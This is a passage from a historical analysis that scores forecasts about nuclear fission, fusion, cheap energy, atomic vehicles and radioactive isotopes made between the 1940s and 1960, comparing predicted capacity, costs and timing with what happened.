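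In July 1947 Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee drafted a public statement along the same lines. It said that natural uranium did not look promising as an adequate source of power, that breeders would need about ten years of research, and that accumulating enough fuel for a strong power industry would then take decades. The committee wanted to correct the belief, held by some eminent scientists, that only the AEC's inaction was preventing cheap atomic power.

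The commissioners were appalled. Lewis Strauss, the banker to whom Szilard had confided his doubts about nuclear power in 1939, was now a commissioner and feared that Congress would refuse to fund the programme. Lilienthal thought that correcting the public's optimism would be a service, but that the statement "might well have finished off the rather fragile life of civilian direction" by helping people who wanted to return atomic energy to the army. The commission put off a decision, but in 1948 it published a warning from the committee that nuclear fuel could not replace a considerable part of the world's power supply for at least twenty years. That was correct, since in 1968 reactors supplied about 1 percent of the world's electricity.

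The committee was right that nuclear power would take decades to grow, but wrong that a shortage of fuel would be the reason. Prospectors found plenty of uranium once governments offered to pay for it. Britain's Calder Hall ran on natural uranium from 1956, and most later reactors used uranium slightly enriched in uranium-235. Breeders have never supplied more than a tiny share of the world's electricity. If fuel had been the only obstacle, nuclear power could have grown much faster than Oppenheimer expected. Other obstacles that he did not discuss, mainly cost, happened to slow it about as much as he had expected the fuel shortage to.

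Some forecasters more hopeful than Oppenheimer also saw obstacles other than fuel. One speaker in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Atomic Energy for Peaceful Pursuits of Man Within Two Years* (1947) thought it quite possible that an important fraction of the world's power would be atomic by 1970, and said the major difficulty was "political and international". Atomic energy supplied under 2 percent of electricity in 1970.

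### Szilard's 15 million kilowatts

*Atomic Energy, a Source of Power or a Source of Trouble* contains one of the earliest calculations of how much electricity atomic energy might supply. It is a typescript in a library at the University of California San Diego, and the library's catalogue identifies it as a speech that Szilard (1947) gave in Spokane, Washington. The text supports this, since the speaker recalls testifying to the Senate's atomic energy committee after the war and refers to John McCloy as president of the World Bank, which McCloy became in March 1947. Leviero's newspaper report of Szilard's testimony in December 1945, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, also gives the speech's central figure of 20 tons of plutonium a year.

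Szilard first estimated how much power uranium-235 could supply. The United States had imported about 400 tons of uranium in one year before the war. That much uranium would contain about three tons of uranium-235, and a plant might extract two of them. Splitting two tons a year would generate 1.25 million kilowatts, about the average output in 1944 of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power system.

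Plutonium offered much more, because reactors could make it from the other 99 percent of the uranium. Szilard assumed that production would grow geometrically. If the country made one ton in 1947, annual output would reach 16 tons in 1951 if it doubled every year, or in 1959 if it doubled every three years. The country could then burn about 20 tons a year and generate about 15 million kilowatts, as much as all American power stations had produced before the war.

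Szilard's physics was right. Splitting 20 tons of plutonium in a year releases heat at a rate of about 47 million kilowatts, and a power station turns about 30 percent of that into electricity, or 14 million kilowatts. But American reactors first averaged 15 million kilowatts over a year in 1975, 16 years later than even his slower case. He had offered his doubling times as illustrations, and said that the real one might be longer than three years.

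Szilard had committed himself more firmly in the Senate, where he said he would not talk about atomic power "if I didn't think it would be cheaper than coal ten years from now". He also expected it to have little effect for perhaps ten years and then, "rather suddenly", to become very important. The sudden rise did happen, as reactors went from supplying 1.4 percent of American electricity in 1970 to 9 percent in 1975. But Szilard had expected it around 1957, which gives a ratio of about 2.4.

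Szilard said in the speech that even if coal were free, electricity from a coal plant would still cost about 4.5 mills per kilowatt-hour, because somebody has to pay for the boilers, turbines and staff. Many later forecasters overlooked this point. A nuclear plant needs most of the same equipment, so free fuel alone could not make electricity "too cheap to meter", the phrase Strauss would use in 1954. Szilard concluded that atomic power would probably never beat hydroelectric power where rivers could supply it, but would have no difficulty competing with coal at $10 a ton, the price in England.

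Official estimates of 1946 were similar. A group of scientists reported to Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, that a 75,000-kilowatt plant would cost $25 million. According to Time, they expected its power to cost 23 percent more than power from coal at $7 a ton. On these figures, nuclear power would have cost the same as power from coal at about $11 a ton, and well below power from coal at Conant's $15. But nobody had yet built a power reactor, so the scientists had to base their estimates on designs.

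### The programmes of the 1950s

By 1953 the AEC was ready to build a full-scale plant. Time's *Atomic Age* blamed the earlier delay on politics more than technology. In October 1953, commissioner Thomas Murray said he hoped to have the plant running in three to four years. It began to supply power at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957, just over four years later, which was 1.2 times the midpoint of Murray's forecast.

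Governments then began to publish targets for whole countries. Britain announced in February 1955 that it would build 1,500 to 2,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1965. (A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts.) Britain raised the target to between 5,000 and 6,000 megawatts in March 1957, after the Suez crisis interrupted its oil supply from the Middle East. Euratom, the atomic energy organization of the six countries that founded the European Economic Community, aimed for 15,000 megawatts by 1967.

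*Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, a 1957 paper for Congress by the economist Tybout, contains the most detailed estimates for the United States. Tybout relied on a panel of power companies, manufacturers and government agencies that Congress's atomic energy committee had appointed. The panel expected reactors to make up 14 percent of new generating capacity in 1970, 44 percent in 1975 and 63 percent in 1980. Tybout assumed that total capacity would grow by 6 percent a year and calculated how many megawatts of reactors the country would add each year. These additions total 46,600 megawatts by the end of 1975.

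| Programme or estimate | Forecast capacity | Capacity at that date | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1955 | 1,500 to 2,000 MW by 1965 | About 2,400 MW | 0.7 |
| Britain, 1957 | 5,000 to 6,000 MW by 1965 | About 2,400 MW | 2.3 |
| Euratom, 1957 | 15,000 MW by 1967 | About 2,000 MW | 7.5 |
| Tybout, 1957 | 2,800 MW in the US in 1965 | About 800 MW | 3.5 |
| Tybout, 1957 | 46,600 MW in the US by the end of 1975 | About 37,300 MW | 1.2 |

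The British figures leave out Calder Hall and its sister station in Scotland, which the government built mainly to make plutonium for weapons.

Britain's first plan was too modest, but its second, in 1957, was too ambitious. The country did not reach about 5,000 megawatts until 1971, which gives the second plan a timing ratio of 1.6. The Euratom countries reached 15,000 megawatts in 1978, for a ratio of 2. These figures were targets as well as forecasts, so governments could miss them by changing their minds, as Britain did in 1960 when it slowed its programme because coal and oil had become cheaper than it expected.

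Tybout's estimate of nuclear capacity in 1975 is surprisingly good for one made when the country had almost no commercial reactors, partly because two errors offset each other. Total American generating capacity grew faster than he assumed, but reactors made up only about 7.5 percent of it in 1975, instead of the 12 percent he implied. His forecast of output was worse, because he expected reactors to run at about 77 percent of their full capacity and they averaged 56 percent in 1975. They generated 173 billion kilowatt-hours that year instead of 316 billion.

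One AEC official, W. Kenneth Davis, had made a higher forecast in 1955, that reactors would provide 38 percent of new capacity in 1970. Tybout reports that Davis was counting on power companies to adopt reactors because others were doing so. That is roughly what happened. American companies ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, before any of the large new plants had run.

The longest-range forecast in Tybout's paper comes from Palmer Putnam, a consultant to the AEC, who wrote in 1953 that reactors would generate 70 percent of American electricity in 2000. The actual share was 20 percent. But Putnam underestimated how much electricity Americans would use, so his forecast of the nuclear heat power stations would use was only about twice the true figure. He also expected reactors to supply heat to buildings and factories, which they hardly do in the United States.

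Later forecasters did worse, although they had running power stations to learn from. Marvel and May's *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* cites a US government forecast that American nuclear capacity would reach 1,200,000 megawatts by 2000, when the actual figure was 98,000. That forecast extrapolated the rapid growth of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Tybout had little growth to extrapolate, so had to compare costs region by region.

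### Fusion power

Oppenheimer testified in 1947 that every month or so a man brought him a scheme for producing energy on earth from light nuclei, as the sun does. He said that all the schemes he had heard were unsound, but that no law of nature ruled the idea out. All of this was correct, and he gave no date.

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made a bolder forecast in August 1955, as president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. He predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner within the next two decades". He said this would solve the world's energy problems for good, because the fuel, heavy hydrogen, is so plentiful in the oceans.

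When controlled fusion was achieved depends on how it is defined. In 1958 physicists at Los Alamos produced fusion reactions in a small amount of hot gas, but the apparatus used vastly more energy than it released. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of heavy hydrogen and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. That was 67 years after Bhabha spoke, for a ratio of 3.4. In April 2025 the same laboratory got 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1 megajoules of laser light. But its lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the whole experiment still uses far more energy than it produces.

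Since Bhabha promised a solution to the world's energy problems, the fairest test is whether a power station has sold electricity from fusion. None had by December 2026, so his ratio is above 3.5 and still rising. ITER, the large international fusion experiment in France, plans to start running on its full fuel mixture in 2039, but its design includes no equipment to generate electricity. Some private companies promise fusion power much sooner. In 2023 the American company Helion agreed to supply it to Microsoft from 2028. If Helion delivers on time, Bhabha's ratio will end at about 3.7.

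Even experts could misjudge their progress toward fusion power. In January 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft, who had split lithium nuclei with Walton in 1932, told reporters he was 90 percent certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from true thermonuclear fusion, in which heat alone makes the nuclei join. By May his laboratory had found that the neutrons came instead from nuclei accelerated by instabilities in the gas, a process that would not lead to a power station.

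Forecasters had much more reason to be confident about fission than about fusion. By 1947 physicists had run fission reactors for more than four years, and the remaining problems were materials, fuel and cost. Bhabha was forecasting that someone would discover how to control fusion. The sun and the hydrogen bomb were evidence that fusion was possible, but neither showed how to contain a gas at many millions of degrees inside a machine.

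The table scores the main forecasts apart from those of Conant's experts. "Magnitude" means generating capacity or output.

| Forecast | Direction | Magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1945 (cheaper than coal; sudden growth) | Right | Not stated | Wrong | Not stated |
| Manhattan District, 1946 (experimental plant) | Right | Not stated | Wrong | Right |
| Oppenheimer, 1947 (demonstration and special uses) | Right | Not stated | Right | Right |
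| Oppenheimer, 1947 (general supply) | Right | Not stated | Right | Wrong |
| General Advisory Committee, 1947 and 1948 | Right | Not stated | Right | Wrong |
| Szilard, 1947 (plutonium) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Murray, 1953 | Right | Not stated | Right | Right |
| Putnam, 1953 (power stations in 2000) | Right | Right for heat, near for share | Not stated | Not stated |
| Britain, 1955 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
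| Bhabha, 1955 (fusion power) | Wrong so far | Not stated | Wrong | Not yet |
| Britain, 1957 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Euratom, 1957 | Right | Near | Wrong | Right |
| Tybout, 1957 (capacity in 1975) | Right | Right | Right | Right |

### Why nuclear electricity fell short

Forecasters in the 1940s worried most about the cost of fuel, but it turned out to be the least important cost. Tybout calculated that uranium metal would add about 0.02 mills to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, out of a total of 7 to 10 mills. He assumed that breeding would let reactors use a third of the uranium mined. An ordinary reactor uses about 0.6 percent of it, but even at that rate the metal would have cost only about 1 mill per kilowatt-hour at 1957 prices.

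The fuels that competed with nuclear power stayed cheap. Szilard expected coal to become more expensive as miners' wages caught up with those of other skilled workers. Instead, machines replaced many of the miners, and the average price of American coal at the mine was about $5 a ton in both 1948 and 1969, although prices in general had risen by half. Oil from the Middle East was also cheap. As late as December 1952, Physics Today's *Commercial Atomic Power* reported an industry spokesman's view that cost would hold back nuclear power for some time.

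Reactor makers seemed to close the gap in the mid-1960s. Resources for the Future's *Some Highlights of 1965* reports that seven American power companies announced new reactors that year, with a total capacity of over 4,000 megawatts and a planned cost of only 4 to 5 mills per kilowatt-hour. WNPR's *Connecticut Yankee and Millstone* quotes the president of a Connecticut power company suggesting in 1963 that all new plants in New England might be nuclear.

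But the reactors cost far more to build than their buyers expected. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Even those begun in 1966 and 1967 had cost about twice their estimates. *How to reduce the price of electricity*, a 1981 article in The Christian Science Monitor that argued for building more reactors, conceded that the cost of power plants was rising faster than inflation.

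Higher interest rates made this worse, because most of the cost of nuclear power has to be paid before a plant sells any electricity. Tybout put the cost of a large nuclear plant and its supporting facilities at $350 per kilowatt of capacity, and that of a coal plant at $135. If each has to repay its cost over 30 years while running at 70 percent of capacity, raising the interest rate from 4 to 8 percent adds about 1.8 mills per kilowatt-hour to the cost of nuclear power but only 0.7 to that of coal power. Szilard had expected interest rates to keep falling, but the US government's long-term borrowing rate rose from a little over 2 percent in 1947 to more than 13 percent at times in 1981.

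Low output also raised the cost of nuclear power. Tybout warned in 1957 that power would cost about 20 percent more if reactors ran at 55 percent of capacity over their lifetimes, instead of the 70 to 80 percent that AEC officials assumed. American reactors ran at close to 55 percent through much of the 1970s.

Historians and economists disagree about how much of the rise in construction costs was due to regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators kept tightening the rules for plants already under construction, and that this alone roughly quadrupled their cost, after adjusting for inflation. In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian put more blame on the original estimates. They argued that manufacturers and governments had repeated each other's optimistic figures until people treated them as evidence, although nobody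 had yet built a large commercial plant.

Both explanations have some support. Builders had to tear out and replace finished work when rules changed, and long delays were especially expensive when interest rates were high. But reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 had already doubled in cost, and many were finished before the strictest rules came in. The earliest estimates must therefore have been too low even for the reactors companies thought they were buying.

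Opponents of nuclear power also reduced the total less than people sometimes suppose. History Matters, an educational website, attributes the American slowdown to a drop in demand for electricity, the antinuclear movement and anxiety after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The accident cannot have started the slowdown, because companies later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand explains the timing better. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades but grew much more slowly after oil prices rose in 1973, so companies no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

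Marvel and May argue that energy forecasts usually fail because of events outside their assumptions, and the oil shock was one such event. Their argument better explains the failure of the forecast of 1,200,000 megawatts than the errors in cost. Construction cost was one of the assumptions, and forecasters could have checked it against the first large plants before extending the trend.

These obstacles did not apply equally everywhere. France responded to the oil shock by ordering dozens of reactors of a few standard designs for a single state-owned company. By the 1990s it got about three quarters of its electricity from them, slightly more than Putnam had forecast for the United States.

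## 1945 to 1960: forecasts of cheap energy, atomic vehicles and abundance

Many people who forecast atomic power stations also forecast that the stations would make energy almost free, and that this would make everyone rich. The stations were built, but energy did not become almost free. Forecasts that the stations would be built need to be scored separately from forecasts of cheap energy, because a reactor can work as designed and still produce electricity at about the same price as a coal plant.

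Economists recognized early that the cost of atomic energy and its effects on the economy were separate questions. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), a paper in the American Economic Review, compared the cost with that of other energy sources before considering the effects. Popular forecasts usually skipped the cost comparison and predicted an age of plenty directly from the energy in a pound of uranium.

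### Strauss and the science writers

People remember these forecasts for the phrase "too cheap to meter", which some now apply to AI. Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, used it on 16 September 1954. *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (Terzic, 2018) gives the occasion as the twentieth anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers. Strauss said it was not too much to expect that "our children" would have such electricity in their homes. He also forecast fast and safe travel, much longer lives, and an end to great regional famines.

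Strauss presented this as his own view, not as government policy. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes him in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* as telling the writers that a "serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but that "as a person" he had no such inhibition. The phrase is still a forecast, but it is unfair to cite it as a promise by the AEC or the nuclear industry.

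A few days later, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked him about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He said he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to meter, as water already was. He said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. He died in January 1974, and a child born in the year of the speech is now 72.

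Given the comparison with water, Strauss may have meant only that an extra kilowatt-hour would cost too little to be worth metering, rather than that it would be free. In 1954 many New York households paid a fixed charge for water, based mainly on the size of the building, and the city did not begin to put meters in nearly all of them until 1988. Even on this reading Strauss was wrong, because American households still pay by the kilowatt-hour. They paid an average of about 17 cents in 2025, compared with about 2.7 cents in 1954, which is about 32 cents in 2025 money, so the real price has fallen by almost half. Most of that fall came before 1970, when reactors still supplied less than 2 percent of the country's electricity.

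His other forecasts in the passage did better.

| Forecast | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Great regional famines only a matter of history | Tens of millions died in China from 1959 to 1961. Famine deaths later fell sharply, but famine returned to Sudan in 2024 | Wrong |
| Fast, safe travel by air | Jet airliners began crossing the Atlantic in 1958, and flying became far safer | Right |
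| Fast, effortless travel over and under the seas | Trains run under the English Channel, but passenger ships did not get much faster | Mostly wrong |
| A lifespan "far longer than ours" | American life expectancy rose from about 70 years to 79 | Right, if nine years is "far longer" |
| The secret of photosynthesis "about to be uncovered" | Melvin Calvin's group at Berkeley had traced the main chemical steps by the late 1950s | Right |

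Atomic energy had little to do with most of these results. Airliners burn kerosene, and vaccines, antibiotics and better treatment of heart disease did more to lengthen lives than reactors did. Plant breeders have used radiation to produce more than 3,000 crop varieties, a small contribution to the food supply. Photosynthesis, a rarely quoted part of the speech, is the exception, because Calvin used radioactive carbon-14 to trace the path of carbon through the plant.

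### Fission or fusion?

Defenders of nuclear power have long argued that Strauss was talking about fusion when he predicted cheap power. Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, said so at a conference in 2003. The Atomic Industrial Forum made the fullest version of the argument in a 1980 article, which cited Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, but could not name it in public in 1954 because it was still secret. That would explain why he did not say where the power would come from.

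Wellock searched Strauss's papers and found no evidence for this. The staff suggested that the speech cover the reactor programme, the new Atomic Energy Act and medical isotopes, and Strauss spoke about the discovery of fission, its products and its economics. Thirteen days before the speech, Corbin Allardice sent Strauss a memo, *National Association of Science Writers Address* (Allardice, 1954), in which he proposed a different subject, the radioactive fallout from very large bombs. He did not mention fusion power either.

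Wellock concludes that Strauss meant fission but spoke only for himself, and the evidence supports both points. A lack of documents is weak evidence about a secret programme, but the broadcast is much better evidence. Reporters had asked Strauss about atomic piles (fission reactors), and he answered that the day might be close. When he disclosed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a "very long range" prospect and stressed the word "very". If he thought fusion was that far off, he is unlikely to have hoped it would make electricity unmetered in his own lifetime.

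The answer affects only the score for mechanism. Fusion has not produced free electricity either, and somebody would have to pay to build a fusion plant, just as with a fission plant.

William Laurence of the New York Times, who heard the speech, thought it was about fission. He wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. Uranium turned out to be cheap, but coal plants were still competing easily in 1964.

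### Why free fuel does not make free electricity

Power companies disliked the new slogan. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain to customers what they were paying for. It added that companies would welcome many more customers, "with a meter in each and every one".

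To illustrate their argument, suppose that $2 of a $10 electricity bill pays for fuel, $3 for the power station, and $5 for wires, meters, repairs and staff. If the fuel becomes free and nothing else changes, the customer saves only fuel's share of the bill, which is a fifth, and still pays $8.

But a reactor costs more to build than a coal plant. Tybout's 1957 figures were $350 per kilowatt for a reactor and $135 for a coal plant, though he expected the cost of reactors to fall to $250. If the part of the customer's bill that pays for building the power station rises in proportion, the increase is larger than the saving on fuel.

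| Part of the bill | Coal | Free fuel, same plant | Reactor at $350 | Reactor at $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $2.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Power station | $3.00 | $3.00 | $7.80 | $5.60 |
| Wires, meters, repairs, staff | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | $10.00 | $8.00 | $12.80 | $10.60 |

The shares are only an example. A factory that uses a lot of power spends a smaller share of its bill on wires and a larger share on fuel, so free fuel would cut its bill proportionately more than a household's. But with any plausible shares, free fuel alone would not bring the bill near zero. The power station and the wires would also have to become almost free, and nothing in the physics of uranium suggested that they would.

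Szilard had raised this objection well before Strauss spoke, pointing out in his 1947 Spokane speech that even free coal would not make electricity free. *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a Harvard Business Review article on a study by the Cowles Commission, a group of economists at the University of Chicago, likewise reported that the cost of capital mattered but the cost of uranium or thorium did not.

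### Would cheap energy have made people rich?

It was natural to suppose that a country with unlimited energy would have unlimited wealth, because higher incomes had gone with higher energy use. Tybout reported that between 1900 and 1950 the real national income of the United States grew 3.83 times and its energy use 3.48 times. In 1952 Burma had the lowest income per person of 42 countries, at $43 a year. The United States had the highest, at $1,857, and used about thirty times as much energy per person as Burma.

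The pattern does not show whether energy use raises income or results from it. People who become rich buy cars, heating and refrigerators, so income also raises energy use. The link has also weakened since then. Between 1973 and 2023, American output more than tripled after inflation, while energy use grew by only about a quarter.

Free electricity alone would have added little to the American economy. Americans spent about $7 billion on electricity in 1954, when national output was about $390 billion. If all of it had been free, including its delivery, the country would have saved 1.8 percent of its output. That equals less than nine months of growth at 2.5 percent a year, which Tybout gives as the recent rate. Fuel made up a fifth of the bill, so free fuel would have saved the equivalent of less than two months of growth.

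This leaves out the new uses that cheap power might make possible, which the optimists had in mind. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950), the book that came out of the Cowles Commission study, rightly looked for them one industry at a time, covering aluminium, steel, glass, fertilizer, chlorine, cement, bricks, railways and home heating. The economist Herbert Simon, later a pioneer of AI, contributed a chapter, *The effects of atomic power on national or regional economies*, which he reprinted in 1982.

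Cheaper electricity would have brought limited gains even in aluminium smelting, where power mattered most. Around 1950 a smelter used about 9 kilowatt-hours to make a pound of aluminium, which sold for about 18 cents. At 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price near a large dam, the electricity cost 2.7 cents, so free electricity would have lowered the price of the metal by about 15 percent. That would have been valuable to aircraft makers, but it would not have transformed an economy. The saving on bricks or bread would have been much smaller.

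Reactors were also poorly suited to transport, which took 30 percent of American energy in 1947, and to heating buildings, which took about a third. Tybout cites Marschak and Schurr's finding that heating a district from a central reactor would be promising only with long, cold winters and some 10,000 people per square mile, as in parts of Chicago, Boston and New York. He thought it "generous" to expect atomic energy to meet more than a quarter to a third of future needs unless people changed how they lived. His figures implied that it would supply about 5 percent of American energy in 1975 and 10 to 20 percent in 2000. The actual shares were a little under 3 percent and about 8 percent, so both forecasts were too high, but within a factor of three.

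Poor countries seemed to have the most to gain, and several optimistic chapters on atomic energy predicted that they would leap straight to modern industry. Tybout was doubtful because these countries were short of capital, which reactors needed more of than any rival power source, and their demand for power was scattered. A nuclear plant a tenth of the usual size would cost $600 to $700 per kilowatt, more than four times as much as a diesel plant. He suggested that such countries take a special interest in solar energy, and wondered what a national effort on the scale of the atomic one might achieve. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station, while solar panels are now common across the continent.

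Sceptics could also go too far. According to Resources' *The Hazardous Crystal Ball*, Sam Schurr thought around 1960 that nuclear electricity was unlikely to be economic on any large scale in the United States by 1975, though he added that this was only how things looked at the time. Reactors supplied 9 percent of American electricity in 1975. Whether they were economic is arguable. Many had cost far more than planned, but the rise in oil prices had also made the alternatives more expensive.

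### Von Neumann's free energy

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first plutonium bomb, had a better argument for free energy than Strauss. He made it in 1955, soon after joining Strauss on the AEC, in a piece for Fortune magazine, which had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country 25 years later. Chief Justice Earl Warren and the politician Adlai Stevenson were among the other contributors (Ellenberg 2025, *Americans to Celebrate*).

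In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) observed that reactor technology was only fifteen years old and that most of the effort so far had gone into making plutonium. He wrote that ten years of large-scale industrial work would surely improve the economics of reactors. He added that fission is not how nature usually releases nuclear energy, so industry might move to more abundant sources.

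In his third and most important step, von Neumann argued that engineers would probably find methods better suited to atomic energy and drop the "kinks and detours" inherited from coal. Reactors still boiled water to turn a generator, just as the first cars looked like buggies. He concluded that in a few decades energy might be free, "just like the unmetered air", and that people would use coal and oil mainly to make chemicals.

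Unlike Strauss, he addressed the cost of the plant as well as the fuel. A reactor that turned nuclear energy directly into electricity would not need boilers, turbines or cooling towers, which account for much of the expense. But nobody has found a way to do this on a large scale. Most of the energy from fission appears as heat in solid fuel, and a steam turbine is still the cheapest way to get a lot of electricity from heat. Spacecraft generators that convert the heat of radioactive decay directly into electricity waste more than nine tenths of it. Even a perfect converter would have needed a reactor, shielding and wires.

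He hedged the forecast with "may". If "a few decades" means thirty years, the wait has already lasted 71 years, and the timing ratio is at least 2.4. In the same essay he declined to say whether there would be a war before 1980, because a firm answer would be "presumptuous". He was right to be careful about war, and he should have been similarly careful about the price of energy.

### Submarines, ships, aircraft and cars

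Strauss predicted that the next generation would travel effortlessly, and many forecasters expected atomic engines to make this possible. Newspapers in 1903 had imagined a car that ran on radium, and Churchill in 1931 had imagined an engine that weighed twenty pounds. Once engineers had reactors, they could see that which vehicles were possible would depend on shielding.

A working reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays that would kill anyone nearby. Each foot of concrete cuts the remaining radiation to very roughly a tenth, so the thickness of the shield depends only weakly on the reactor's power. A reactor a thousand times less powerful needs a shield only about three feet thinner. Tybout wrote that even a small reactor might need several feet of concrete. For a car reactor only two feet across, a concrete shield five feet thick on every side would weigh about 60 metric tons.

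The US Navy correctly foresaw that nuclear power would suit submarines. In June 1939, months after the discovery of fission, the physicist Ross Gunn of the Naval Research Laboratory pointed out that a uranium engine would need no oxygen, so a submarine could run it without surfacing. *Nautilus* proved him right when it first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, and it travelled under the ice to the North Pole in 1958. A submarine can carry a reactor's heavy shield because it has to weigh as much as the water it displaces in order to dive. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, said the reactor had cost about seven times as much as an oil-fired plant of the same power, which the Navy paid because no other engine could do the job.

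**Merchant ships.** A cargo ship could carry the weight of a reactor too, but its owner had to make a profit. Rickover estimated that nuclear fuel for a commercial ship would cost about 50 times as much as oil for the same power, and hoped to reduce this to 15 or 20 times within five years. Congress authorized a nuclear merchant ship anyway in 1956. The *Savannah* cost about $47 million, more than half of it for the reactor and its fuel, and needed subsidies until the government retired it in the early 1970s. Only Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union built others, one each. High costs had already made nuclear merchant ships impractical, and fear of accidents added to the problem. When the Japanese ship *Mutsu* leaked radiation on its first trial in 1974, fishermen kept it out of port for weeks. Atomic icebreakers did succeed, starting with the Soviet *Lenin* in 1959, because refuelling in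 the Arctic is so difficult that the extra cost was worth paying.

The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days, and the government spent about $1 billion trying to develop one between 1946 and 1961. A converted B-36 made 47 flights with a working reactor on board, but the reactor never drove the engines. The crew sat in a compartment lined with lead and rubber that weighed about 11 tons. Designers could save weight by shielding the crew more than the reactor, but then the aircraft would endanger mechanics on the ground. A crash could also scatter radioactive fuel. The weight of the shielding was the main obstacle, followed by these safety risks. By the time President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, long-range missiles had removed most of the need for such a bomber.

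In 1958 Ford showed a scale model of the Nucleon, a car with a small reactor in the back that would run for 5,000 miles before it needed new fuel. Ford was counting on someone to invent much lighter radiation shielding, but nobody did. Even with lighter shielding, it would have been hard to make the car safe in a collision.

Atomic energy did come to power some cars indirectly. Tybout thought it could power transport only through electricity, perhaps with overhead wires on main highways and storage batteries elsewhere. Highways never got the wires, but batteries improved so much that more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 could run on electricity from the grid. In France, most of that electricity comes from reactors.

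### The forecast that succeeded: radioactive isotopes

The New Republic (1947) wrote that atomic energy was fast becoming the basis of an "alchemical" industry. Neutrons in a reactor do turn one element into another, and the products became useful almost at once. In August 1946 the laboratory at Oak Ridge sent its first shipment of reactor-made carbon-14 to a cancer hospital in St. Louis. By 1957, according to Tybout, American science and industry were using radioactive isotopes on a large scale.

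Szilard had forecast this in January 1939, in the same letter to Strauss in which he doubted that nuclear power would pay. Soddy had already written about medical uses of radium in 1903.

A radioactive isotope behaves chemically like the ordinary form of its element, so the body handles both in the same way. A doctor can give a patient a tiny amount and follow where it goes by detecting the radiation its atoms emit as they decay. The thyroid gland collects iodine, so doctors can use radioactive iodine to check whether the gland is working and, in a larger dose, to destroy a tumour there. The isotope that hospitals use most is technetium-99m, which has a half-life of six hours. Doctors use it to examine the heart, bones and other organs, and it now helps to diagnose tens of millions of patients a year. Fermi had unknowingly made technetium, element 43, in 1934.

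Isotopes avoided the problems that held back cheap power and atomic cars. A hospital needs less than a millionth of a gram at a time, so a small lead container provides enough shielding. Isotopes could be made in reactors that governments had already built to produce plutonium or do research. For many purposes they had no cheaper competitor, whereas uranium had to compete with coal. Forecasters who started from a job that only radioactive atoms could do were right about isotopes and submarines, while those who started from the amount of energy in the atom were usually wrong about what people would do with it.

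In the scores below, "magnitude" means the effect on prices, wealth or energy use.

| Forecast | Direction | Magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1939 (submarines) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Right |
| US Air Force, from 1946 (atomic bombers) | Wrong | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong |
| Strauss, 1954 (too cheap to meter) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Strauss, 1954 (photosynthesis) | Right | Not stated | Right | Right |
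| Laurence, after Strauss's speech (only hydroelectric power could compete) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right about cheap fuel |
| Von Neumann, 1955 (free energy) | Leaned wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong so far |
| Rickover, 1956 (merchant ships too costly for now) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Right |
| Tybout, 1957 (share of all American energy) | Right | Right | Not stated | Right |
| Ford, 1958 (a design for a car) | Wrong | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong |
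| Schurr, about 1960 (not economic on a large scale by 1975) | Leaned wrong | Not stated | Leaned wrong | Not stated |

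## How the forecasts score when taken together

Just over a hundred forecasts now have scores, and the table below contains 30 of them. We chose them to cover every period and subject, and favoured forecasters who made definite predictions on several points. A different 30 would give somewhat different totals, so we use all the scored forecasts where we can in the tests that follow.

"Wrong" includes "wrong so far" and "leaned wrong". "Mixed" means the process has worked for bombs but not yet for power. A dash means the forecaster did not specify the point. "Abundance" covers cheap energy and atomic vehicles.

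| Forecast | Claim | Subject | Direction | Technical magnitude | Social magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soddy, 1909 | People will learn to release the energy in uranium | Power | Right | Near | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| Rutherford, 1914 | Controlling radioactive decay does not look promising | Power | Right | – | – | – | Right |
| Wells, 1914 (fiction) | Atomic bombs fall on cities in 1956 | Weapons | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
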